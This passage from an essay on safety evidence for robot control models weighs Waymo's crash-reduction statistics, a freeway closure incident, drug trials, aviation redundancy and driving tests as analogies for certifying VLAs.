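Waymo's system has more parts than a single network that turns camera images directly into steering. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), the company says it trains large networks together but keeps explicit intermediate results, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

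The 82 percent figure therefore shows that a system with large learned components can build a strong safety record without a proof that covers all of it, though it doesn't show that an end-to-end policy without those checks would do as well.

Driving is also easier to evaluate than housework. Every trip is the same kind of task, and police and insurance records provide a crash rate for human drivers. A kitchen robot performs many different tasks, and nobody keeps comparable records of how often people drop glasses or scald someone while cooking. A company could use the same statistical methods for its robot, but it would have to collect the human data first.

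#### What the average misses

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued its service on city streets.

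The closure incident is consistent with the 82 percent figure. An average over 270 million miles reflects mostly ordinary driving, so a car can have an excellent average and still handle one unusual situation badly. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone also adds miles but no injuries to the record, so a safety case based only on injuries would leave out this warning.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that some safety problems become apparent only when a system operates in the real world. A move from city streets to freeways, or from one family's kitchen to another's, can put the system in situations that its earlier record doesn't include.

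Software updates also weaken the record. Suppose Waymo's half a million weekly rides average five miles each. The fleet then needs more than two years to drive 275 million miles, and the company will probably change its software many times in that period. Adding up the miles makes sense only if later versions are no more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers can support that assumption by running each new version through recorded situations before release, but this can miss new faults that appear only in other situations. Gao and colleagues also note that new weights need validation before release. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable updates in their risk assessment.

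Waymo also analysed its own data. It had to decide which crashes to count and which human drivers were comparable, and it benefits from a favourable result. The reduction is large enough to withstand some error in these choices. If the human crash rate in the comparison were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would shrink from 82 to 64 percent. A much smaller error could erase a kitchen robot's 10 percent advantage over its competitor. Outside researchers can also check driving data against crash reports, whereas perhaps only the manufacturer knows how often its kitchen robots drop things.

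### Aircraft parts, drugs and human drivers

A product can be acceptable without a proof. Regulators approve aircraft parts, drugs and human drivers largely based on tests. At the seminar that Zheng and colleagues report on, Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo and the University of Alberta similarly argued that foundation models, the large pretrained networks that VLAs build on, require statistical analysis instead of the yes-or-no answers that formal methods give for traditional software.

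These three cases are a good argument against banning every robot that lacks a proof. But in each case, regulators rely on something besides the tests, and a VLA doesn't automatically provide it.

Drug trials compare randomly assigned groups, and patients later receive the same drug that was tested. Even so, trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, it could still affect almost one patient in 1,000. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors and regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. If a VLA receives new weights every month, each update is more like a new drug, because the robot no longer runs the model that was tested.

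Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can run the 3 billion hours of tests needed to confirm that rate, so engineers combine tests of parts with an analysis of the design. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test rates like one in 100,000, and they work hard to make the channels independent. Two copies of a VLA that receive the same picture and the same noise will make the same mistake, so a second copy adds almost no protection. A mechanical force limit can work independently of the VLA, but it only protects against accidents that involve too much force.

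A driving test takes less than an hour, which is far too short to measure a crash rate. Examiners can rely on it because they already know a lot about how people cope with changing conditions. Someone who stops for a red light on a sunny day will almost certainly recognise one in light rain. Evaluators can't assume the same of a VLA. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, π0.5's performance collapsed under strong blur.

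Robot makers could still release robots gradually, as drug makers do with new drugs. Suppose a company puts its robot in 100 homes for a year, with ten runs a day in each. If all 365,000 runs pass without a serious accident, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious accidents in those homes is below one in 100,000 runs. This assumes that the company doesn't change the network during the year and that accidents don't cluster in particular homes.
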